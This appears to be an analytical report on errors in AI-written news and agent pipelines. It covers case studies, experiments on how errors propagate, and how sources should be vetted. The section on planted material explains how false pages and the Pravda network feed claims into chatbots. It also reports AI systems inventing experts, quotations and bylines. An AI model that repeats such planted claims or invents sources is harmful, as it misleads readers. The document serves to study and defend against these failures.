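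Aggregators also carry material from sites with much less to lose than *The Economic Times*. DeSmog's *AI ‘Slop’ Websites Are Publishing Climate Science Denial* (2025) describes an article on a site called Climate Cosmos that cited a "Global Climate Research Institute". The institute does not exist, and neither does Kathleen Westbrook, whose profile on the site was later renamed "Henrieke Otte". The US aggregators MSN and NewsBreak carried the article, although MSN's rules for partners prohibit false information. Looking up the institute automatically or contacting its supposed staff would have been quick.

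### Quartz, January 2025

Quartz, a business news site then owned by G/O Media, had used AI for standardized reports on company earnings. In January 2025 its "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom" began publishing general news assembled from other outlets' articles. Harrison Dupré examined one of these articles in *Quartz Just Published an AI-Generated Article That Absolutely Butchers the Situation*. The Quartz article was about Suni Williams and Butch Wilmore, the NASA astronauts who were stranded on the International Space Station after Boeing's Starliner spacecraft failed.

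The Associated Press reported on the pair's first spacewalk together. GV Wire, a smaller news site, carried the AP article, and Quartz drew on that copy. Quartz reported in its headline that the astronauts "took their first spacewalk". Harrison Dupré concludes that the AI apparently dropped the word "together", which made the statement false. Both were experienced spacewalkers, and Williams had been outside the station only two weeks earlier. Quartz also credited the reporting to an editor at GV Wire, not to the AP, so a reader trying to trace the error would have started with the wrong person.

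A second error was more serious. Quartz reported that the astronauts' mission "was prolonged to accommodate a series of crucial maintenance tasks". They were actually staying longer because Boeing's spacecraft had failed, and they did the maintenance in the meantime. The origin of this error is less clear, but a likely explanation is that the model's source material mentioned both the long stay and the maintenance, and the model presented the maintenance as the cause.

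To catch the first error, an agent would have to compare the headline with the sentence it came from and check whether any missing word changes the meaning. Catching the second error requires a provenance record, because a reviewer who looked for the passage giving maintenance as the reason would presumably have found none. Checking that the article's links worked would have caught neither error.

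Quartz listed its sources at the top of each article, which many AI-written sites don't do. But Aftermath, which first reported on the articles, found that one story about Reddit cited Yahoo and the New York Post, neither of which had done the original reporting. Yahoo had republished an article from the Daytona Beach News-Journal, and the Post cited NBC News.

Some of the sources appeared to be automated themselves. Harrison Dupré noticed in *Quartz Is Publishing AI-Generated Articles Based on Other AI Slop* that Quartz repeatedly cited Devdiscourse, a site with a huge output and no named authors on its summaries. For a story about insulin prices, the first source on Quartz's list was a Devdiscourse article illustrated with a garbled version of the drug maker Novo Nordisk's logo, which read "NORDIISK STIAPLAME". The logo was so obviously wrong that it suggests nobody had looked at the source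 page. She does not identify a false claim that passed from one site to the other, so the example shows only that errors could spread this way.

Yet G/O Media said that staff reviewed every AI story before publication, according to *Quartz has been quietly publishing AI-generated news articles* (2025), a TechCrunch report reposted by Creative Collaboration. If so, the reviewer passed a wrong headline and a wrong explanation of one of the best-known space stories of the year. Gizmodo's *Quartz's New AI Slop Is Regurgitated AI Slop* adds that the system published the same story about Samsung phones twice under different headlines, which a quick look at the home page should have revealed. It looks as if staff approved articles without really reading them, though a tired reviewer who did read them could have missed the same errors.

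Quartz has since changed hands. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found that by October 2026 nearly all of the website's daily reporting was bylined to one person, Cris Tolomia, who appeared to rely heavily on AI. Tolomia's byline was on at least 52 articles on October 8 alone, mostly rewrites of other outlets' work. Even a 12-hour working day would leave less than 14 minutes to choose, write and check each article.

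### How the errors came to light

The table lists one missing check for each case. For Quartz it covers the spacewalk headline, the error with the clearer history.

| Case | Origin | Transmission | Time to detection | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Airlines | A 2002 article on a page dated 2008 | "Most viewed" box, Google News, newsletter, Bloomberg | 34 hours after indexing, 23 minutes after the Bloomberg posting | Take the date from the article or a court record |
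| Earthquake | A revised 1925 record, emailed with the date 2025 | USGS alert, Quakebot, Twitter | Retracted after 20 minutes | Reject any earthquake not dated within the past hour |
| BNN Breaking | A photograph added to a rewritten article | BNN, MSN, Edge home page | Deleted after a day | Show a person only if the source names him |
| *The Economic Times* | An invented quotation | Newspaper, MSN, chatbots | A day | Require a record of the interview |
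| Quartz | A word dropped from an accurate report | AP, GV Wire, Quartz | A day | Compare the headline with the source sentence |

None of the accounts describes an automatic check finding the error. United, Fanning and Jankowicz were each the subject of a false report and had a strong reason to object. The earthquake report was implausible to anyone in southern California who had felt nothing. Quartz's error was found because a journalist who knew the story happened to read the article. The systems that passed the reports along had no such information, and several made the error more convincing by adding a new date, a reporter's name or a better-known site's logo.

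The United case also shows that an error can go unnoticed until it reaches someone who can recognize it. The old article was available through Google News for more than a day, apparently without complaint. Once it reached Bloomberg, United saw it within minutes. A publisher who waits for complaints will therefore hear soonest about errors that have already reached a large audience.

The missing checks all look easy in hindsight, which is a reason for some caution. A rule that held back every undated page would have stopped the United story, but it would also hold back many accurate pages, and nobody has measured its false alarm rate on these sites.

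A larger problem with learning from such cases is that the table can include only errors that someone noticed. An article on a dull subject may never reach a reader who could spot a wrong figure in it. Invented people cannot report errors, just as they could not answer Maier's survey. In Techdirt's *Slop journalism*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, reported in June 2026 that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five EFF experts in two months, none of whom existed. EFF could recognize the names as false because it knows its own staff. If the site had attributed the same quotations to an invented organization, as Climate Cosmos did, no one could have done so.

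Collections of cases have the same bias. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, keeps a running list for Press Gazette and asks readers to send in anything she has missed. One entry concerns The New York Times, which presented an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. An error like this has a good chance of being caught because both the newspaper and the politician are famous. The list shows what kinds of error occur, but not how often, because it leaves out correct articles and errors that nobody reported.

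The detection times are also biased toward short ones. The table excludes errors that nobody has found, and people remember and write about the errors that came to light within a day. The typical false statement on an automated site may last for months or never be corrected.

Brown Brothers Media is an example of how many false reports could be missing from the documented cases. The company bought established news sites and filled them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month according to *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026). In 2025 it boasted of more than 50 million page views a month. *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that one of the company's sites, Space Daily, published articles under the name of a NASA engineer who did not exist. The false byline is well documented,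 but it is little evidence of how many claims in those articles were false.

An answer would require checking a random sample of articles claim by claim, including the ones that looked fine. That is now harder. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that Brown Brothers started deleting large amounts of material when the reporters began asking questions, and that it had halted publication by September 30, 2026.

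## How an error changes as it passes between agents

Readers of the Quartz story about the astronauts saw only the finished article, so they could not tell which step introduced its errors. To trace errors, researchers run their own pipelines and save what each agent writes. Two such experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, false figures became harder to detect as they moved along the chain, while in the other, the answers became less faulty with each agent.

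### From a wrong number to an approved report

For *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), Singh and Pawar built a chain of four agents that turns company filings into financial reports. The Researcher, the only agent given the filing, copies figures out of it. The Analyst calculates growth rates and ratios from the Researcher's text. The Writer turns the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose, and the Reviewer checks whether the prose is internally consistent.

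They illustrate the danger with Boeing's cost of goods sold, roughly what the company spends on making its products:

1. The Researcher gives the cost as $71.2 billion. The true figure is $63.1 billion.
2. The Analyst calculates a rise of 8.3% over the previous year.
3. The Writer reports that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and links the rise to supply chain disruptions.
4. The Reviewer approves the text as well structured and soundly reasoned.

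A checker can find the error in the Researcher's text by comparing one number with the filing. Once the error is in the growth rate, the checker also needs the previous year's figure and must repeat the calculation. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure was right, the true cost fell by about 4%, and the Writer is explaining a rise that did not happen. The supply chain explanation is also a new claim, which comparing numbers would not test.

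Singh and Pawar used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of expert-answered questions about real company filings. Right after the Researcher's step, a program falsified two or three figures per question, 346 in all. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

Two checkers then examined every agent's text. One, the language model GPT-4o, had no sources and had to find suspicious claims by reasoning. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers with the correct ones. The table shows the share of the 346 planted errors that each checker flagged.

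| Text examined | GPT-4o without sources | Number matching with the answers | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations. The Reviewer changed little of the text and had little effect on the results.

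Part of the decline probably occurred because agents left some of the planted errors out of their text, although Singh and Pawar interpret it as errors becoming invisible. The percentages are shares of all 346 planted errors, including any that were left out. A Writer limited to 500 words cannot use every figure. In a later run with a different model and no checks, about 39% of the planted figures were missing from the final text. Checkers cannot flag a figure that was left out, but it cannot mislead readers either. The 23.7% of errors that neither checker flagged at the end is therefore an upper limit on the share that were both present and undetected.

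GPT-4o's results are also hard to interpret because Singh and Pawar do not report its false alarm rate. GPT-4o detected 50.9% of the errors in the final text, which could be a good result or no better than guessing, since a checker that flagged half of all claims at random would also catch about half of the errors.

### What a stronger model can and cannot notice

Singh and Pawar next gave four other models the Researcher's text, where the errors should be easiest to find. The models found from 51.4% of the errors (Llama 3 70B) to 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B). They found 71% to 98% of the false percentages but 49% to 86% of the false dollar amounts.

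This difference makes sense because moving a profit margin by 10 points often produces a number that no company in the industry would report, while $71.2 billion and $63.1 billion are both believable costs for Boeing. A model can't work out by reasoning alone which one is in the filing. Newer models would probably do better on this test, partly because they may have memorized figures from old filings, but that won't help them with a figure that a company released this morning.

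Singh and Pawar estimate that even Qwen would detect only 60% to 65% of the errors in the final text. They calculated this from the declines in the first experiment and did not test it.

### Was it the timing?

The third experiment compared three versions of the pipeline, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks, one had a check after the last agent, and one had a gate at each of the three handoffs. At each gate, a program compared the figures with reference values and attached a correction for the next agent.

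| Result | No check | Check at the end | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors left in the final text | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 26 of 140 | 28 of 140 | 96 of 140 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify". The experiment doesn't show this, because the checks differed in more than their timing. The gates could get an error corrected, but the check at the end could only detect errors and couldn't correct the text, send it back or block it. Because that check left the text unchanged, the difference between 60.7% and 58.4% can only be random variation between runs.

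A check at the end might have stopped most of the faulty reports if it had been able to block them. In the first experiment, the number-matching program still flagged 67.1% of the planted errors in the Reviewer's text. Each report had two or three planted errors, and a single flag is enough to hold a report back. The gates would still have an advantage, because they repaired reports that a blocking check would only have held. Measuring the effect of timing alone would require giving both checks the same power to correct or block reports.

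The gates also had reference values that a newsroom often lacks. A company's filing can supply these values for an earnings story, but a gate would still let inherited errors through in a story based on a founder's thread on X. The experiment covered only numerical errors, and Singh and Pawar note that they did not test any smaller than 5%. Wrong names and invented causes would need a different check.

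In Singh and Pawar's detailed results, the gate after the Researcher flagged 261 of the 346 errors, yet 70.2% of the planted figures were still in the Analyst's text. The gate after the Analyst flagged 179 errors, at least 174 of which the earlier gate had also flagged. The Analyst had evidently kept many wrong figures even though a note gave the right ones. The share fell to 24.6% only in the Writer's text, so the gate after the Analyst worked mainly as a second reminder. Singh and Pawar recommend investing in the gate after the Researcher first, but they never ran the pipeline with that gate alone.

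Agents also dropped the wrong figure without adding the right one for 87 of the 266 errors that the gates caught. Singh and Pawar attribute the lower quality score mostly to these gaps. The score measured only whether a report was consistent with itself, so a fluent report about a false figure could score well. Only one of the gates' 266 interventions targeted a correct value. Together the gates added about 0.9 seconds, which is a short delay even for a site that publishes within six minutes of an event, as RuntimeWire did.

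### The survival formula

Singh and Pawar also propose a formula to predict how many errors will survive in a chain of any length. It multiplies the escape rates of the gates. For their three gates, this gives:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The formula therefore predicts that 10.6% of the errors will survive, but the measured figure was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to changes in how the agents wrote numbers, for example "$71.2 billion" in one place and "71.2B" in another.

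The larger problem is that the formula ignores correlated errors. If each gate's misses had been independent of the others', all three together would have missed about 37 of the 346 errors. They actually missed 80, or 23.1%. The gate after the Researcher missed 85, and the two later gates found only five of those. The correct calculation uses the later gates' escape rate for the errors that had already escaped once:

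(85 ÷ 346) × (80 ÷ 85) ≈ 0.246 × 0.94 ≈ 0.231

All three gates ran the same kind of program against the same reference values, so when one could not match a figure, the others usually could not either.

The 89.3% figure for the gate after the Writer is also misleading. It is the share of all 346 errors that the gate did not flag, but only about 85 of the planted figures were still in the Writer's text. The gate flagged 37 errors. If all 37 were among those 85, its real escape rate was about 57%. The same calculation gives about 26% for the gate after the Analyst and 22% for the gate after the Researcher. By this measure, the errors were almost as easy to detect in the Analyst's calculations as in the raw figures, but much harder to detect in the Writer's prose.

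The formula also treats every undetected error as one that reaches the reader. With no gates, every error goes undetected, so the formula would predict 100% survival. The measured figure was 60.7%, because agents left some of the errors out. With the gates, 80 errors went undetected but only 56 planted figures remained in the final text. The formula underestimates how many errors the gates miss and ignores the ones that agents omit. These two mistakes partly cancel out, which makes the formula look more accurate than it is. A publisher should not use it to decide whether another gate is worth adding.

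### A chain in which the answers improved

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had language models write about ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire, in 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three. Their software split each answer into claims and gave the answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, based on how well the claims matched a set of reference facts and on a language model's judgment. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, measured separately, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

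An answer can get a better hallucination score by making fewer risky claims, without making more true ones. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next. In 54.6% of cases, the next agent corrected a claim or made it less wrong. The error persisted in 21.3% of cases and got worse in 7.3%. Another 11.4% of the claims disappeared, and in 3.8% of cases an agent distorted or needlessly removed something correct.

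The outcomes probably differed mainly because of what each agent could see. Every agent in these chains received the original prompt and all earlier answers, so it could go back to the question and notice where the answers disagreed. Singh and Pawar's Analyst saw only the Researcher's text. The agents' tasks also differed, since Jamshidi and colleagues had each agent improve an answer to the same question, whereas the Analyst and Writer built new claims on an old one.

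The topics also made correction easier. Any large language model is trained on a lot of text about photosynthesis, so a later agent can correct an earlier one from its training, but it usually can't do that for this morning's news.

Part of the improvement may also come from the choice of models. In the main runs of three-agent chains, GPT-5.3 seems always to have answered first and Llama 3 70B last, since Llama's average score matches the last agent's to six decimal places. A separate test varied the order. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first and about 0.33 when it answered last, while chains that ended with Llama finished at about 0.27. Very roughly, then, seeing earlier answers accounts for 0.09 of the 0.15 improvement, and using a different model at the end accounts for the rest.

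Jamshidi and colleagues list tests with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents but report no results for them. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether a specific falsehood, such as the wrong Boeing figure, would have survived. A single agent that retrieved documents before answering reached an accuracy of 0.815, higher than the three-agent chain's 0.769. For a publisher, giving one agent good sources looks more useful than adding two agents without any.

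### How doubt disappears

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment, but other researchers have tested what happens when models repeatedly reword a text. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) covers chains in which models mainly translated a text again and again. Longer chains distorted the information more, and adding languages or models often made this worse. Stricter instructions reduced the distortion, as did controlling the temperature, which sets how randomly a model chooses words.

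The same setting may have the opposite effect on expressions of doubt. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measures how rewriting changes the certainty of a statement. Distortion rose by 9% to 20% when the models always chose the most probable next word. When the models paraphrased their own output up to five times, distortion toward less certainty stayed below 15% throughout for four of the five models, so a publisher cannot count on repeated rewriting to add the caution that a draft lacks.

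A model can recognize that a source is weak and still fail to pass this on. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) contains 100 scenarios about invented facts in which several web pages repeat a claim from one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. GPT-4o recognized the problem in 97 cases when asked directly about the sourcing. When it wrote a summary and then answered from the summary alone, it presented the claim as established in 76 of the 100 answers. That number fell to 3 when GPT-4o's own label about the sourcing was attached to the summary.

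Jiao and colleagues repeated this with four OpenAI models and labels from Claude Opus, which had identified every weak source correctly. None of the 400 answers about weak claims presented them as established, while all 384 answers about well-sourced claims did. The labels worked as well in a fixed English sentence as in a data field. They worked because the next step received the judgment unchanged, without a summary that could soften or omit it.

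Agents pass on a wrong label just as reliably as a correct one. When a deliberately weak model supplied the labels, the answers presented 159 of 164 wrongly labeled claims as established. The labeling agent therefore has to be tested on both weak and strong sources before anyone relies on it. Jiao and colleagues used a single claim in each test, whereas a news article contains dozens, and they did not test whether labels stay attached to the right claims in a longer text.

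### Which agent made the error?

Singh and Pawar planted every error right after the first agent, which gives early checks an advantage. In a real pipeline, any agent can introduce an error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors that arose naturally in three open-source systems that search the web and write reports with citations. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the finished reports came from the agent that assembles the report. The figure was 52.6% for MS-Agent and 100% for TrajectoryKit.

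Most of these errors in AI-Q were missing or incomplete citations, which do not make a claim false. But about 60 of the roughly 73 fabrications traced in AI-Q's reports also came from the assembling agent. A gate at the first handoff would not have caught any of these, because they did not exist yet.

The tracing method makes the last agent look worse than it is, because it works backward from the finished report and stops at the first mistake it finds. Suppose an early agent invents a claim and attaches a citation to it, and the assembling agent then drops the citation. The method records a citation error by the assembling agent and never reaches the agent that invented the claim.

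Earlier agents were not reliable. Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each agent in AI-Q and found mistakes in 70.8% of those from the agent that writes research notes, compared with 30.9% for the assembling agent. Agents that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in only 0.9% of sentences in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q's summaries of several documents, 62.0% of sentences had mistakes. The models also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging sources, but it suggests that merging is risky.

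Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's assembling agent excerpts from the sources instead of the research notes. Across 50 questions, the share of claims supported by their cited sources rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of citations that fit their claims rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. Each figure has a standard error of two to four points, so chance could explain part of the gain. Adding one sentence that told the agent not to use information without a citation helped about as much.

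A publisher who finds an error may want software to identify the agent responsible, and researchers have made progress on this. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task of finding the agent and step that caused a failure. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, while the best accuracy for the exact step was 14.2%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that traces how information flows between steps, then looks for the correction that would have prevented the failure. On one part of the same test collection, it identified the agent in 74.1% of cases and the exact step in 32.8%. On the other part, it identified the agent in 66.7% and the exact step in 50.0%.

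The step that caused an error is harder to find in a longer chain. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 693 records of agents at work, and the best model found the responsible step in 41.1% of the faulty records. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on records of up to five steps to 23.9% on records of eleven or more. These results probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary cases, because Liu and colleagues excluded every record on which four models fully agreed. Even so, a publisher needs to save the text of every handoff so that a person can trace an error when software cannot.

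Singh and Pawar cite AgentHallu as independent confirmation that early errors dominate. It can't confirm this, because in it Liu and colleagues define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have fixed the result. When an answer contains several such errors, the earliest always counts as the responsible step, however much harm the later ones did.

### Where to place the checks

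The safest rule is to check each fact before any agent calculates with it or rewords it, and to pass the source passage along with the text. The early check is the simplest because a program or a person can compare the fact directly with its source. Passing the source along keeps that comparison possible later. The Reviewer in Singh and Pawar's pipeline could not have found the true Boeing figure, because nobody had given it the filing.

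For a story about a company's earnings, this would mean four things:

- After an agent extracts the facts, a gate compares every figure, name, date and quotation with the source snapshot. It replaces a wrong value in the data itself, since agents may ignore a note telling them to use another number.
- Ordinary code calculates growth rates from the checked figures and records which figures it used. An editor who later finds a wrong figure can then recalculate everything that depends on it.
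- The writing agent receives the source passages and fixed labels such as "single anonymous source". The software attaches the same labels to the finished draft, so that the next check does not depend on how the writing agent phrased its doubts.
- After the last agent that changes any wording, including the headline, another gate compares each sentence with its source passage. It needs the power to block publication.

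The last comparison is necessary even if every extracted fact was correct. It could catch the Writer's unsupported explanation about supply chains, or the missing "together" in Quartz's spacewalk headline. It should use a different method from the first gate, because the same program is likely to miss the same errors.

A publisher that can run only one gate should probably put it at the end, as long as the gate has access to the sources and can block the article. An early gate can't catch errors that later agents add. This judgment rests on indirect evidence, because none of these experiments compared early and late gates with equal powers. Most publishers probably won't have to choose, since matching numbers after extraction takes less than a second.

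Each publisher can also test its own chain using old stories whose facts it has confirmed. It could plant errors in every agent's output and run the pipeline without publishing. Recording which gates catch which errors would show where the chain is weak and whether a second gate catches anything the first missed.

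## Deciding which sources to admit

A gate that compares a draft with its source snapshot will pass an error inherited from the source, because the two agree. Catching these errors requires deciding which pages may supply facts before any agent starts extracting them. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so a page that fails early takes almost no effort to reject.

### Existence, origin and date

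Before admitting a source, the software has to open the page. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that AI search tools made up links and cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. A program can test a link in seconds and save a copy of the page at the same time. It should also look for evidence of any institution or person the page relies on that doesn't lead back to the page itself.

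A language model should not decide which sources to admit by how credible their names sound. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of contradictory facts about invented people, buildings and products, credited to invented sources. Most of the models favored facts from a government agency or newspaper over facts from a private person or social media user. Every model also favored a fact with a named source over one without.

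Next, an agent follows credits and links back from each claim to find its primary source. It should record the whole path, because the claim may have changed as it was copied. If the path ends at a page that credits nobody and describes no reporting of its own, the claim has no known origin and fails the check.

The pipeline also needs to determine when the event happened, when the text first appeared and when someone last changed it. A check that took the event's date from the text or an official record and rejected old events would have stopped both the United Airlines story and the earthquake report. Publication dates are easy to falsify, and BNN Breaking backdated a story, so the software should log when it first retrieved each page and compare the stated date with archived copies.

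### Who stands behind the claim

An agent then looks for the person or organization responsible for the claim and what they gain from it. Invented experts can pass this check if it is done carelessly. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, describes "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, who appeared in the media more than 30 times within months, commenting on subjects ranging from home offices to retirement.

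Waugh found no sign of her practice online, and her photograph and much of her output appeared to be AI-generated. Her profiles on Facebook and LinkedIn led back to Davincified, a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits and presented her as its expert in residence. She did not answer requests to verify her identity. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, removed her.

An agent that searched for her name would have found Forbes and Glamour, and might have taken 30 appearances as proof of her standing. It would do better to ignore anything the expert or her employer could have written, which for a therapist leaves a professional register or a clinic's staff list. Some real therapists would appear in neither, but leaving one out does little harm in a story about arranging a home office.

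The owner of a site matters as much as the author, and ownership can change. Space Daily had been operating for more than three decades when Brown Brothers Media bought it. Besides its invented NASA engineer, the site had a "Dr. James Whitfield", supposedly a researcher at the European Space Agency, but the agency told Futurism it had no record of him working there, Tangermann reports. Brown Brothers conceded that until May 2026 its publications had used bylines that did not identify real people. A check that relied on the site's age or reputation would have admitted articles under these bylines.

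### Five articles, one source

The last check is whether the source is independent of those the pipeline already holds. Suppose a battery maker claims in a press release that its new cell keeps 90% of its capacity after 2,000 charges, and the pipeline finds five articles that give the figure.

| Article | What the agent finds | Origin of the 90% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Trade site | Most of the release, word for word | The company |
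| News agency | A rewritten release that credits the company | The company |
| National newspaper | A credit to the news agency | The company |
| Business magazine | An interview in which the chief executive repeats the figure | The company |
| AI-written site | No credit, but the newspaper's misspelling of an engineer's name | The company |

All five count as one source. The magazine did its own reporting, but the person it asked works for the company. The AI-written site does not disclose its origin, but the misspelling reveals it, because two people writing separately seldom make the same odd mistake. Identical quotations or an unusual phrase can also reveal copying.

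An article can be an independent source for one claim but not for another. If the magazine also phoned a carmaker, which confirmed ordering the cells, the pipeline would have a second source for the order but still only one for the 90% figure. A second source for that figure would be a laboratory or customer that had tested the cells itself.

Agreement among independent sources can be much stronger evidence than agreement among copies. Suppose that one press release in ten overstates its figure. Five articles copied from the same release will then all be wrong one time in ten, as often as the release itself. If five laboratories each got the figure wrong one time in ten, and their mistakes were independent, all five would be wrong only once in 100,000 cases.

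Once an agent has traced a claim's origins, ordinary code should count them, because language models tend to count copies as if they were separate origins. In the experiments with invented sources, Schuster and colleagues could reverse a model's preference for the more credible source by repeating the claim from the less credible one. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, but the models kept as little as 72.5% of their original preferences about sources.

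Taking a majority vote among search results doesn't solve the problem either. In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) took 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs and simulated two users. One believed the first search result with a definite answer, and the other took the majority of the first three. When the correct answer was yes, the first user was right more than 88% of the time and the second more than 91%. When it was no, the first user was right only 32% to 45% of the time, and consulting three results made little difference. They did not check whether the pages had copied each other, so shared origins are only one possible reason the extra results helped so little.

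*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), describes a real case that resembles the battery example. Researchers asked two models whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. GDI says it had not. Claude Sonnet 5 answered that every report it found came from Russian state media citing the Russian Defense Ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral Large replied with a plain yes, naming the ministry as its source.

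Over eight attempts at the same question, Mistral Large also gave inconsistent answers, which ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to presenting it as settled fact. A publisher therefore can't rely on a model to notice, while writing, that sources share an origin. Tracing sources to their origin should be a separate step, and the writing agent should receive the result as a fixed label.

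### AI-written pages in search results

*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) appears to be the source of the 16% figure that Diakopoulos mentioned to WIRED. Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. WIRED instead describes four topics and lists Claude among the tools, so it may be referring to a later version.

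The tools cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified about 16% of those as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The 16% is a share of readable cited pages, although WIRED's wording suggests it is a share of the times people used the tools.

The true share of AI-written pages is probably higher. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, and it missed 31.4% of them. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages and never wrongly flagged a human text, about 23% of the pages would be AI-written. This estimate is rough because nobody confirmed that AI had written all 105 articles.

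The study did not check whether the AI-written pages were accurate, and many may be. Their main weakness as sources is that they rarely contain first-hand information. A model that writes a page about a flood draws on other pages or its training, so an agent that cites that page is citing a second-hand account at best. RuntimeWire's article about Parka is one exception, because agents examined the software themselves.

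For a news pipeline, tracing each claim to its origin is therefore more useful than trying to ban AI-written text. A ban would rely on a detector that misses nearly a third of such pages and can also exclude good sources. Some of the flagged pages were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, where a scientist may have used a model to polish the account of a real experiment.

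Blocking whole sites would work badly too. Of the sites whose pages the researchers could read, 28% had at least one AI-written page among those cited, and two-thirds of those sites had only one. The 25 sites that the tools cited most often supplied 2.9% of the AI-written pages. The rest came from a great many sites that the tools seldom cited. Jacobs reports in *Researchers find AI search pulls from the internet's fringes* that other researchers have also found that AI search tools often use less popular sites than ordinary search engines do.

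Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, is written by AI. In tests by the Guardian, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited it as a source, for example on the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. Particle.news' *Tests Show ChatGPT’s GPT-5.2 Citing xAI’s AI‑Written Grokipedia on Niche Topics* counts nine citations across more than a dozen prompts, mainly on obscure or sensitive subjects. GPT-5.2 did not cite Grokipedia on widely covered subjects such as the January 6 attack on the US Capitol.

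These tests were small, and OpenAI has since replaced the model they concern. But a pipeline can treat any encyclopedia the same way, whether people or software wrote it, by following an entry's references and admitting those, never the entry itself. The tools in Allaham and Diakopoulos's study cited Wikipedia more than any other site. According to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), some of Wikipedia's source links have led to Russian propaganda sites.

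AI-written pages can also draw on earlier AI answers, which makes the sourcing circular. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) reports on simulations in which search models that used AI-generated reference material became increasingly likely to make the same recommendations. The research came from Graphite, which sells advice on becoming more visible in AI search. The simulations concern recommendations, but a fact-checking agent faces a similar risk, since a second chatbot that agrees with the first may be repeating its answer.

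### Planted material

Some people write false pages so that AI tools will find them. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described a harmless test in which he posted an article on his own website calling himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and citing an invented championship. Within a day, Google's Gemini, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

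Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for that subject. His page therefore had almost no competition. Researchers call a subject with few reliable pages a data void. Asking who supported the claim would have exposed it, because Germain was the only source for his own talent.

The Pravda network is a much larger attempt. Its roughly 150 sites do no reporting of their own and copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. These articles cannot confirm one another, however many an agent finds.

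Researchers disagree about how much the network influences chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. Lawfare reports that they repeated the claims as fact a third of the time, the result that made the network famous. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that NewsGuard had not published all its questions and had grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

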